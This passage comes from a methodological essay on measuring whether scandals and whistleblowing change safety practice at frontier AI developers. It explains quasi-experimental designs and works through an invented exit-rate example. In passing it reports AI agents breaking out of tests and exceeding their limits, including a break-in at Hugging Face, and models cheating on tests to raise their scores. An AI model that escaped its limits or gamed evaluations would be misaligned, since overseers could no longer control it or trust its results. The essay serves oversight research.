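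Investigators can compare all versions of a safety framework sentence by sentence and code each change as stronger, weaker or neutral. They shouldn't know which version came before the scandal when they code the changes. The same method works for whistleblowing policies. Investigators should also check other people's summaries against the documents, since a copy of AIWI's table from June 2026 still listed Anthropic's policy as unpublished months after it had come out.

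System cards also show which dangers the developer tested for, which outside groups took part, and how many days passed between the model's release and the card's publication, all of which can be tracked over time. Another possible measure is testing time, from the day testers first get access to the day of release, which a rushed launch should shorten. But a model can do damage before its release, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. For a danger like the July break-in, the relevant date is the start of internal use, which developers seldom publish.

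Counts of safety papers are hard to interpret. AI Lab Watch's list, the best known, was last updated in September 2025. The institute has since added newer papers and more companies, so a rise in the combined count could come from the change in who compiles it. Publication rules such as Google DeepMind's embargo can also distort the count.

Measured results are the scarcest kind of evidence on safety practice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible behaviour. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs its own tests on many companies' models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8 percent of cases, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Such tests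 could show whether a company's models behave better after a scandal if they were repeated over several years. The first round can't show this because there are no earlier figures to compare it with. It also measures the models more than the company's care in handling them.

### Hidden substitution

After a scandal, a company benefits most from improving the safety practices that outsiders can see. Hidden substitution occurs when a visible practice improves while an unobserved one weakens, often because both depend on the same people.

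Suppose a developer has 20 safety staff, of whom five test models for published reports and 15 monitor what its agents do internally. After a scandal, it hires two more testers and moves eight people from monitoring to testing, which leaves 15 on published tests and seven on monitoring. Its system cards become much longer and its safety team has grown by 10 percent, and both changes would probably raise its score on a safety index. But the number of people who might notice an agent breaking out of a test has fallen by more than half.

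The summer 2026 index shows how much a developer's visible safety practices can differ from those outsiders don't observe. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. The institute published the ranking in July, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's monitoring weakened as its testing improved, so this isn't evidence of substitution. The institute had also given the company only a D+ in the area that includes internal monitoring. But someone who judged OpenAI by its tests alone would have had little reason to worry about how it ran them.

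An investigator who counts only public measures can miss real improvements. A developer may strengthen its defences against hackers without announcing it, because the details would help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute doesn't try to grade spending on protecting model weights, since companies rarely disclose it.

The best protection against counting only visible changes is to choose which practices to measure before looking at the company's response, and to include some that bring it no public credit. Examples are the number of staff who monitor agents and the hours that pass before someone notices that an agent has exceeded its limits. Total spending is also useful to measure, because a team that writes a longer system card without growing has less time for other work. Most of these figures exist only inside the company. Former employees can sometimes supply them, and an outside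 inspector could check them if the company didn't know in advance which ones the inspector would ask for.

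## Choosing a comparison that can show cause

The simplest way to estimate a scandal's effect on safety practices is to measure them before and after the scandal and take the difference. This works only if the practices would otherwise have stayed the same, which is rarely true at an AI developer.

Scandals tend to follow unusually bad periods. Suppose a developer averages four serious incidents a quarter, but by chance one quarter has nine. That quarter is the most likely to make the news. The next will probably have about four again even if the company changes nothing, so comparing the two quarters would make it look as if the scandal had prevented five incidents. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Averaging over the year before the scandal reduces the error but doesn't remove it, since quarters of 4, 4, 4 and 9 still average 5.25.

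Rapid growth distorts the comparison in the other direction, because more use brings more incidents. If a company's use of agents doubles and its incidents rise from 10 to 15 after a scandal, its safety practices may still have improved, since without the scandal there might have been 20.

Quasi-experiments are ways to estimate an event's effect when the event wasn't randomly assigned. They differ mainly in what they use to approximate what would have happened without the event.

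### Extending the company's own trend

An interrupted time series needs many measurements of one company. The investigator fits a line to those before the event, extends it past the event and compares it with what happened:

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the outcome at time t, a is where the line starts and b is its slope. The event happens at time T, and Dₜ is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The effect is an immediate jump, c, plus a change in slope, d. The last term, eₜ, is chance variation.

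Suppose the time a developer takes to notice that an agent has exceeded its limits falls by two hours a month, from 40 hours in January to 30 in June. A scandal breaks on July 1, and the time drops to 20 hours that month, then keeps falling at the old pace. The average for the second half of the year is 15 hours, 20 fewer than for the first half. But the average would have fallen by 12 hours anyway had the old trend continued, so the scandal's effect is eight hours.

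This works only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else changed the outcome at the same time. The second condition is hard to meet in 2026. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and its finding that Astra might be at the Critical level were only weeks apart, and a line fitted to OpenAI's data alone can't separate their effects.

Product behaviour suits the design best, because outsiders can measure it as often as they like. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how often five AI models refused requests on social issues, and four of them changed over time. One OpenAI model changed how it handled content about Israel at a time that could suggest a response to outside pressure, but OpenAI's models changed unevenly and the study doesn't test that explanation.

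### Subtracting another company's change

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison company to show what would have happened at the affected one:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the affected company's figures before and after the event, and C₀ and C₁ are the comparison company's. If the affected company raises the share of agent runs it monitors from 40 to 70 percent while the comparison company raises its share from 50 to 65 percent, the estimate is 30 minus 15, or 15 percentage points.

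The companies may start at different levels, but the comparison works only if they would have changed by the same amount without the event. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. If it holds, the subtraction removes the effect of anything that influences both companies equally, such as better monitoring software.

*Beyond Code* (2025) used the design to study Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, comparing software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal. The comparison is fairly convincing because the ban had nothing to do with how much code Italians were writing. A similar comparison would be less convincing for a scandal at an AI company, because scandals usually have a lot to do with how the company was already behaving.

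The closest study of companies' own responses concerns facial analysis. The Gender Shades audit had publicly named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii for software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The rates for the same group at Amazon and Kairos were 31 and 22.5 percent.

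But there is no C₀ here, because the first audit didn't measure Amazon or Kairos, so nobody can tell how much they had changed. If Amazon's error rate had been 60 percent at the time of that audit, it would have improved about as much as the companies that the audit embarrassed. A commentary in Communications of the ACM also notes that the study doesn't prove that the audit caused the companies to respond. Still, publicity probably played some part, since all three audited companies quickly acted on the fault that the audit described.

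A follow-up, *Saving Face* (2020), compared tasks within companies. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them, and larger gaps on other tasks. This comparison removes differences in management and staff, but it can overstate the effect of the audit if a company moved effort from other tasks to the audited one without outsiders knowing.

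### Checking whether the gap was already growing

Nobody can verify parallel trends directly, but an investigator can check whether the companies moved together beforehand. An event study estimates a separate gap for each period:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ βₖDᵢₜₖ + eᵢₜ

αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between companies, and λₜ accounts for changes that all companies share in a given period. Dᵢₜₖ is 1 when company i is k periods from its event and 0 otherwise. Each βₖ is the gap between affected and comparison companies, relative to the gap in the last period before the event. The coefficients for earlier periods (leads) should be close to zero, while those for later periods (lags) show how the effect develops.

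*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) shows why it is worth checking the leads, which are the estimates for the months before an event. It studies Project Glasswing, in which software vendors used AI to search their own code for vulnerabilities. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57 percent fewer vulnerabilities in it than researchers with no such exposure. But the monthly coefficients were mostly positive in early 2025 and drifted towards zero during that year, so part of the later fall may have happened without the launch.

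Finding leads (estimated effects before the event) close to zero is only mildly reassuring. Kwon and Roth (2024) warn in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* that tests for earlier differences in trend may have too little statistical power to detect them.

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, therefore ask how far the trends could diverge before a finding fails. One version of their method limits the divergence after the event to a multiple, M, of what the investigator saw before it:

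largest change in the gap per period after the event ≤ M × largest such change before it

M limits how far the gap between two companies could drift each quarter after a scandal for reasons unrelated to it, as a multiple of the largest quarterly change beforehand. Suppose the gap never moved by more than two points from one quarter to the next before the scandal, and the estimated effect in the first quarter afterwards is six points. If M is 1, drift could account for two points either way, so the true effect is between four and eight. If M is 3, the range runs from zero to 12, so the scandal may have had no effect, which makes 3 the breakdown value. Drift can accumulate, so if the estimate is still six points in the third quarter, the breakdown value for that quarter is only 1. Allowing for sampling error would lower both breakdown values.

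According to a post on the World Bank's development blog, a longer record before the event gives any difference in trends more time to emerge, but records at AI developers are short. Even a breakdown value of 1 may be too lenient a standard for them, because a major launch or a new law after the scandal can change the gap more than anything did in the quiet quarters before the scandal.

### Combining several companies

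Sometimes no single rival resembles the affected company. Synthetic control, which Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller set out in a 2010 paper, uses a weighted mix of several:

effectₜ = Yₜ − (w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ)

A synthetic control is a weighted average of unaffected companies, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The investigator chooses the weights so that the average follows the affected company as closely as possible before the event, and assumes that it would have kept doing so if the event had not happened. Abadie and colleagues combined other American states to estimate what cigarette sales in California would have been without the state's 1988 tobacco programme. By 2000, actual sales were about 26 packs per person per year lower than this estimate.

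For AI developers, the outcome could be the number of days they test a model before release. Suppose the average for companies B and C matched company A's figure for two years before a scandal at A. After the scandal, A tests for 45 days, B for 24 and C for 44. The average for B and C is 34 days, so the estimated effect of the scandal is 11 extra days of testing. If A had always tested for longer than any rival, no weighted average of its rivals could match it, because an average can't exceed its highest value.

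Researchers judge such a result with placebo tests, which repeat the calculation on units where no effect should exist. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that posts in one website's section for AI-generated material increased after the United States passed the Take It Down Act, a law against sharing intimate images without consent. The departure from the synthetic control was the largest of the 51 calculated, which gives a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02. With one affected AI developer and four others, the p-value can't be lower than 1/5, however large the effect.

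### Comparing either side of a legal threshold

Some laws apply only above a certain size. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it:

effect = lim(x↓c) E[Y | x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | x]

This is the average outcome just above the cutoff c minus the average just below it, where x is the measure of size. The method works if cases near the cutoff differ only in whether the law applies, and if companies can't choose which side they fall on.

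The EU's AI Act sets such a line by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists the duties this brings, including model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity measures. But *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted only about 20 models above the line in early 2025, and describes techniques that make a model more capable while using less computation in training. A developer could therefore stay below the line on purpose. Frontier models had already passed it by 2024, so an estimate based on models near the line would apply to smaller developers.

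California's SB 53 is even less suitable. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, and LawAI could name only one. In either case, the design would measure the effect of a law, which might include whistleblower protections, but not the effect of a disclosure.

### Events on different dates

Scandals strike different companies at different times. Researchers long handled this with a two-way fixed effects regression, which estimates one effect, β, for all companies and dates:

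Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Dᵢₜ is 1 once company i has had its event. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that β is a weighted average of many smaller comparisons. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) explains that some of these compare companies affected later with companies already affected by an earlier event.

Suppose a scandal raises the share of monitored runs by 10 percentage points in its first year and by another 20 in its second. Company A has its scandal in January 2025 and company B in January 2026, and nothing else changes. During 2026, B's share rises by 10 points and A's by 20. Comparing B with A would suggest that B's scandal reduced monitoring by 10 points, when it actually raised monitoring by 10. The comparison would have been correct if effects were immediate and then constant, because A's share would have stayed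 level in 2026, but scandals rarely have their full effect at once.

Researchers still use the older regression. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) applies it to state laws on AI in election campaigns, and its estimate could be wrong if the laws' effects grew over time.

Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), published in a journal in 2021, by estimating a separate effect for each group and period:

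ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(0) | G = g]

ATT is the average effect on the treated. Group g contains the companies whose event came in period g, Yₜ(g) is their outcome at time t, and Yₜ(0) is what that outcome would have been without the event. To estimate the ATT, the investigator takes the change in the group's outcome from the period before g to time t and subtracts the change over the same time at companies that have had no event by t. The investigator then averages these estimates and states the weights used.

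In the example above, B has no clean comparison in 2026, so the method correctly produces no estimate. Frontier developers are nearly in the same position because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have all had a public scandal or a damaging disclosure, which leaves very few unaffected companies to compare them with.

### When the comparison companies change too

A scandal at one company can also change its rivals. Suppose that both the affected and the comparison company would have changed by u without the scandal, which adds x at the affected company and y at the comparison company. Difference-in-differences then gives:

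estimate = (u + x) − (u + y) = x − y

The estimate is the scandal's effect on the affected company minus its effect on the comparison company, y. With a synthetic control, y is the weighted average of the effects on the companies that make up the control. The table shows the estimates when a scandal raises the share of monitored runs at the affected company by 20 percentage points.

| Response of the comparison companies | Effect on them (y) | Estimate (x − y) |
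|---|---|---|
| They change nothing | 0 | 20 |
| They copy part of the reform | 8 | 12 |
| They copy all of it | 20 | 0 |
| They relax while attention is elsewhere | −5 | 25 |

If every rival copies the reform, the scandal has made the whole industry safer and the estimate is zero.

Spillovers of this kind are likely among AI developers. Anthropic found breaches by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. Staff also carry ideas with them when they change companies. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern of OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers moving to Anthropic, and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites evidence that companies acquire technical know-how by hiring engineers from knowledgeable rivals. Spillovers can also pass through shared suppliers. If an outside testing firm tightens its methods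 after a scandal at one client, its other clients get stricter tests too.

Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. If five people leave one company's 50-person safety team for a rival's team of the same size, the first team shrinks by 10 percent and the second grows by 10 percent. Comparing the two gives an estimated loss of 20 percent, although nobody has left the field. The Glasswing study found a similar shift, in which outside researchers kept looking for vulnerabilities but moved to other code. Share price comparisons have the same problem. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel raising the share price of its rival AMD, which would distort an industry index used as the comparison.

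An investigator can choose comparison companies with fewer links to the affected one, but these will usually be less similar to it, which makes the assumption of parallel trends less plausible. Comparing every company with its own earlier trend also helps. If they all improved at the same time, the scandal may have affected all of them, even if the difference-in-differences estimate is zero. A new law or tool could also explain the improvement.

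### Other obstacles at AI developers

Scandals often happen at companies that are already getting worse. Suppose a developer's incidents have risen from 10 to 14 a quarter and would have reached 18, but a scandal keeps them at 14. A rival stays at 10 throughout. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero, although the scandal prevented four incidents a quarter. Regression to the mean biases the result in the opposite direction, and an investigator may not know which bias is larger.

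Whether an incident becomes a scandal also depends on the company. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 AI incidents, found that the likelihood of a public response varies with context, including who built the system. Comparing incidents that drew a response with those that didn't would therefore partly compare famous companies with obscure ones.

Difference-in-differences also requires that the affected group's outcome not change in anticipation of the event. Formally, according to *Trade, Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), the group's average outcome before the event must equal what it would have been if no event were coming. If a company reacts when a reporter calls, a comparison that starts on publication day breaks this condition. Laws cause the same problem. According to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, so developers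 had three months to prepare before it took effect.

Subtracting a rival's change removes the effect of a law only if the law affects both companies equally. Model launches create the same problem because they bring more users and more work for safety staff, and rivals launch on different dates. Comparing companies at the same number of weeks after a launch would reduce the resulting error, but it would leave fewer weeks to compare.

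### Company, team, person or product

With so few companies, it is tempting to study something more numerous.

| Unit | What a study could test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Whether total incidents or safety policies change | Fewer than ten comparable cases |
| Team | Whether the team at the centre of a scandal changes more than others | Staff and new rules spread between teams |
| Person | Whether close colleagues of a dismissed researcher resign or stop reporting | Outsiders rarely have the records |
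| Product | Whether a model's behaviour changes after public criticism | Says little about how carefully the company works |

Adding more units to a study doesn't increase the number of events it covers. If a scandal affects 1,000 employees at once, their records can show in detail what happened at that company, but they are still evidence about one scandal.

Individual records are most useful when people are affected on different dates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its programmers to use AI. Because some programmers responded sooner than others, it compared each one's output before and after they started using the tools. Its simulation shows that aligning everyone on the date of the order instead makes a sudden jump in output look like a gradual rise. An AI developer that trained its teams in successive months to report incidents could likewise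 compare each team's results before and after its own training.

Whistleblower laws may offer natural experiments inside companies, in which circumstances divide people into groups much as an experimenter would. Since August 2, 2026, an engineer in a developer's Paris office has had EU protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act, while a colleague doing similar work in San Francisco usually has not. Both have the same management and are exposed to the same scandals. If internal reports rose faster in Paris, protection would be a plausible reason. This comparison would require the company to share its reporting data by office and the two offices to do comparable work.

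Choosing at random which products' faults to publicize would give stronger evidence. An auditor could test 40 AI products for minor faults, publish the results for a random 20, and test all 40 again a year later. This would supply the baseline that the facial-analysis study lacked. The design would be hard to justify for serious dangers, because the auditor would be withholding the results for half the products from the public.

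### What researchers have studied so far

No published study appears to have used any of these designs to estimate how a whistleblower, a protest departure or a scandal changed safety practice at a frontier developer. Related work mostly measures other outcomes. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) found that 120 AI service failures reduced the value of the listed companies involved. Finance researchers also call this an event study, but it measures how investors responded, and a company can lose value without becoming safer.

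There are few frontier AI developers to compare, so Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, looked far beyond them. They searched more than 8,700 firms and found 125 sets of published principles for responsible AI. Each one-unit increase in a firm's postings for AI research jobs was associated with 22 percent higher odds of having such principles. AI patents had no similar association, which makes an interest in AI alone a less likely explanation. The result fits Wiblin's argument that companies fear losing talent, but it is a correlation, and the study measured whether firms had published principles, not what they did in practice.

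The most promising raw data are in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Only seven developers have at least two labelled versions. Anthropic has nine, xAI five and Google DeepMind four, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have two each. Two versions show only one change, which isn't enough to establish a trend before an event.

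Zhu also compared the changes with the developers' own accounts of them. By a strict standard, the accounts failed to identify 64 percent of material changes, including 70 percent of those that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact figures are uncertain. About 75 percent of the changes weakened a commitment and 25 percent strengthened one. At these rates, an investigator who relied on the developers' accounts would find that about 35 percent of changes strengthened a commitment.

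## A worked estimate with one affected company

This example estimates how a scandal changed the rate at which safety staff left the company involved. The figures are invented because frontier developers don't publish the necessary exit records.

Developer A keeps 100 safety staff and replaces everyone who leaves. Eighteen left in the 12 months before the scandal, and 24 left in the six months after it.

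before: 18 ÷ (100 × 12) = 1.5 percent a month

after: 24 ÷ (100 × 6) = 4.0 percent a month

A's exit rate therefore rose by 2.5 percentage points. Over the same months, the rates at five comparison developers changed by +0.2, +0.9, −0.4, +1.6 and +0.2 points, an average of +0.5. The difference-in-differences estimate is 2.5 minus 0.5, or 2.0 points a month. For a team of 100 over six months, that means 12 extra departures, half of the 24 that took place.

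The arithmetic above takes a few minutes with a calculator, but it is much harder to estimate how easily a gap of 2.0 points could have arisen by chance.

### The tempting calculation

Suppose the investigator treats every exit as a separate event, unrelated to the others. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is then:

√(18/1200² + 24/600²) = 0.0089, or 0.89 points

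A's change of 2.5 points is 2.8 times as large as this (z = 2.8). Chance alone would produce a change at least that big, in either direction, about once in 200 tries, so the scandal's effect looks well established.

But this calculation leaves out the comparison developers, so it only tests whether A's exit rate changed. It also assumes that staff leave independently, although they often leave in groups.

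More staff would make the mistake worse. If A had 1,000 safety staff, with 180 exits before the scandal and 240 after, its rates would be the same, but the standard error would fall to 0.28 and z would rise to 8.9. A pay offer that tempts a tenth of the team would still tempt a tenth of a larger team. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent methods, explains that shocks common to a whole group don't average out as the group grows.

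Standard regression software can do even worse. Researchers often use "cluster-robust" standard errors, which allow for shocks shared by people in the same group. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) explain in *Inference with few treated units* why these errors fail with one affected group. The regression fits that group perfectly, leaving no unexplained variation there, so the software in effect treats the group's noise as zero. In the example, it would report a standard error of about 0.3, putting the estimate more than six standard errors from zero. When Alvarez and colleagues simulated one affected unit and 100 unaffected ones, with no real effect, the equivalent test found an effect 84 percent of the time instead of the correct 5 percent. They advise researchers not to report these standard errors in such cases.

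### Using the spread between companies

The five comparison developers show how much an exit rate can move without a scandal. Their changes have a standard deviation of 0.77 points. The estimate contains A's own noise plus the noise in the average of the other five, so:

standard error = 0.77 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.84

The new figure is close to the 0.89 from the earlier calculation only by coincidence. It includes the effects of anything that makes whole companies differ, such as pay offers and reorganisations, so it wouldn't shrink much even if every team were ten times larger.

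Five numbers are a poor guide to a spread, however, and the true standard deviation could easily be much larger than 0.77. The usual interval of about two standard errors either side is therefore too narrow. Donald and Lang (2007), in *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data*, showed that in some cases with few groups the right multiplier comes from the t-distribution, which allows for this uncertainty. Its degrees of freedom are the number of groups minus two, which gives four for six companies, and the multiplier for a 95 percent interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78:

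2.0 ± 2.78 × 0.84 = −0.3 to 4.3 points

The p-value, which is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the scandal had no effect, is about 0.08. With 27 exits after the scandal instead of 24, it would have been about 0.04, low enough for most journals to call the result significant.

In numbers of people, the interval runs from two fewer departures to 26 more. The upper end is impossible because only 24 people left. The method assumes that shocks follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and are equally variable at every company, and a normal curve allows exit rates below zero. The interval shows that the estimate is imprecise, but its exact endpoints mean little.

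### Conley and Taber's method

Conley and Taber (2011), in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, found a way to drop the normal curve. They start by splitting the estimate into two parts:

estimate = true effect + noise in the affected group

With many comparison groups, the noise in their average disappears, but the affected group's own noise remains. The investigator can't estimate the size of that noise from one group, but can estimate it from the comparison groups if their noise has the same distribution. The investigator therefore calculates how far each comparison group's change lies from their average and checks whether the estimate for the affected group would be unusual among those deviations.

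Conley and Taber's main example is a scholarship programme in the US state of Georgia, with 41 comparison states (counting the District of Columbia) and data on about 35,000 people. They estimate that the programme raised college attendance by 7.8 percentage points. Standard errors clustered by state give a 95 percent interval of 5.8 to 9.7 points. Conley and Taber's method gives a much wider interval of −1 to 21 points, which includes zero.

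For Developer A, the five deviations are −0.3, +0.4, −0.9, +1.1 and −0.3. None is as large as 2.0, so the basic version of the method gives a p-value of zero. Five comparisons can't justify that result, and the method was never meant for so few. Alvarez and colleagues recommend a modified version that also works with few comparison groups. It includes the affected company among the possible results, which turns the method into a placebo ranking.

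### The placebo ranking

The investigator repeats the calculation for each company, subtracting the average change at the other five.

| Company | Change in exit rate | Change minus the average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| B | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| C | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| D | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| E | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| F | +0.2 | −0.8 |

Company A has the largest increase of the six. If the scandal had no effect and was equally likely to happen at any of them, the affected company would have the largest increase one time in six. The one-sided p-value, which counts only increases, is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17.

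That is the lowest p-value possible with six companies. To reach 0.05, the investigator needs 20 companies, A and 19 others. Alvarez and colleagues ask for 20 others, which would make the lowest possible p-value just under 0.05. There aren't 20 frontier developers, and adding smaller AI companies to reach that number would mean comparing A with firms whose staff get quite different job offers.

The t-distribution gives a lower p-value, 0.08, because that method also uses the size of A's lead. This figure is reliable only if the values follow a normal distribution, and five companies are too few to check that.

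The ranking also relies on a questionable assumption, that every company was equally likely to have the scandal. If A was twice as likely as each of the others, perhaps because it takes more risks, the p-value becomes 2/7, or 0.29. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, ran this kind of check on the study of California's tobacco programme. California ranked first of 39 states, which gives a p-value of 0.026. With their refined test, the p-value stayed below 0.05 until they allowed a state's chance of being the one with the programme to differ from an equal chance by a factor of about 1.4.

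### Ways around the limit of one in six

Lei and Sudijono's refined test leaves out two units at a time, which produces many more comparisons and so finer p-values. It gave few false alarms in simulations with 30 American states. But with only six companies, their proof guarantees, for any given set of data, only that a test at the 5 percent level will give a false alarm at most one time in six, which is no better than the ranking.

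Another option is to add placebo dates. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) does this when it has few comparison units, by treating various earlier dates as if the new rules had begun then. With five comparison companies, Developer A would need 14 placebo dates to bring the smallest possible p-value down to 1/20. Each date needs 18 months of records, so 14 periods without overlap would require 21 years of records. Overlapping periods would require fewer years but would count the same resignations repeatedly. Exit rates from a company's early years may also be a poor guide to how much they fluctuate now.

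Scandals at more of the developers would improve the test most. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) points out that six groups can be split into three affected and three unaffected in 20 ways, just enough for a test at the 5 percent level. If three of the six developers had scandals and their exit rates rose more than those of the other three, the p-value would be 1/20 without adding any companies. The investigator would have to assume that the scandals were comparable, and would still need three developers without one.

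With one affected company, even a valid test will usually miss a real effect. In Conley and Taber's simulations with 100 groups, their method detected a real effect in about 15 percent of trials when one group was affected and about 55 percent when five were. A p-value of 0.08 or 0.17 is therefore very weak evidence that the scandal had no effect on departures.

### Changing one choice at a time

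Each row below changes one decision and leaves the rest of the example as it was. The p-values come from the t-distribution.

| Choice | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 2.0 | −0.3 to 4.3 | 0.08 |
| Leave out three dismissals | 1.5 | −0.8 to 3.8 | 0.15 |
| Allow for a spillover of 0.3 points | 2.3 | just below 0 to 4.6 | 0.05 |
| Drop company E | 2.3 | 0.4 to 4.2 | 0.03 |
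| Assume A's rate normally fluctuates 1.5 times as much as the others' | 2.0 | −1.3 to 5.3 | 0.17 |

If A fired three of the 24 people over the scandal, its later exit rate counting only resignations is 3.5 percent. This rate is better for judging whether the scandal drove people away.

Spillover biases the estimate in the other direction. If the scandal also raised exits at the comparison developers by 0.3 points, the original estimate is too low by the same amount. The 0.3 in this row is a guess, because nobody can observe the actual spillover.

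Company E has the most effect on the p-value. Its exit rate rose by 1.6 points without a scandal, and an investigator could easily find a reason to exclude it, such as a recent reorganisation. Dropping it raises the estimate slightly and makes the remaining companies look much more alike, so the result becomes significant at the 5 percent level. But E is the best evidence in the data that exit rates can jump for reasons unrelated to a scandal. The reason for excluding it may be good, but an investigator who thinks of that reason only after seeing the figures shouldn't be trusted to decide whether E is excluded.

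The last row drops the assumption that A's exit rate is normally as steady as its rivals'. That assumption would fail if A's safety team were smaller than theirs, since chance makes the exit rate of a team of 25 vary about twice as much as that of a team of 100. Alvarez and colleagues note that Conley and Taber's standard method finds too many effects when the affected group is relatively small. Newer methods, including the one in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025), weaken the assumption of equal noise, but the investigator can't estimate A's normal noise when A is the only affected company. The investigator has to choose a plausible limit on how much A's noise differs from its rivals' or report how large that difference must be before the conclusion changes.

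### What to fix in advance

An investigator who can choose among these rows after seeing the results can report a p-value anywhere from 0.03 to 0.17. The remedy is to publish a dated plan before collecting the exit records. It should settle:

- the event, its date, and whether dismissals belong to it;
- who counts as safety staff, and whether a move to another team is an exit;
- the periods to compare, here 12 months before and six months after;
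- the comparison developers, and the only grounds for dropping one later;
- the main test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and how it allows for teams of different sizes;
- the range of spillovers to try, and how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the result;
- every outcome the investigator will measure, with a promise to report them all.

The last item guards against mistaking a chance result for an effect. Even if a scandal had no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of them had a p-value of 0.08 or less.

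The plan should also cover what to do when reasonable methods disagree. Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-value from every method whose assumptions seem plausible. Relying on the largest p-value keeps false alarms within the chosen limit if at least one method is valid, but makes real effects harder to detect. For Developer A, the p-value is 0.08 using the t-distribution and 0.17 using the ranking, and neither is low enough to conclude that the scandal drove staff away.

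The result would justify a statement like this: "In the six months after the scandal, safety staff left Developer A at a rate about two percentage points a month higher than we would expect from the change at five similar companies, or roughly 12 extra departures. With so few companies to compare, we can't rule out that the difference was due to chance."

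## What quasi-experiments found in other industries

With only six AI developers to compare, researchers can hardly tell a large effect from chance. Those who study accounting fraud, tax evasion and workplace safety can compare hundreds or thousands of companies. Some have estimated how companies' conduct changes after an insider makes an accusation or the press reports a violation, and most of them found that it improved. Whether AI developers would react the same way depends on why those companies changed.

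### After an employee's accusation

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared American companies that had faced a whistleblower's allegation with control firms. The cases came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, which also handles complaints from employees who say a company punished them for whistleblowing. The sample was 317 public companies with such a complaint between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*.

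After the allegations, financial misreporting and tax aggressiveness (how hard a company pushes to reduce its tax bill) fell significantly at these companies compared with the control firms. Both effects lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. Wilde says in Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference* that this happens because a complaint warns managers that federal regulators may soon look at them more closely. If so, the companies responded more to fear of regulators than to what the employee told them.

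The main doubt is that the improvement may be regression to the mean, since employees are most likely to blow the whistle when a company's accounts are unusually bad. The two years of better conduct don't rule this out, because a company that had returned to its normal level would stay there. Comparing these companies with control firms whose accounts were equally bad would remove much of this bias, but the control firms may have had a bad year for different reasons.

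As POGO notes, the sample also leaves out whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation complaint. It would therefore exclude companies that thanked the employee and fixed the problem, as well as companies where the employee quietly gave up.

### The threat of a paid whistleblower

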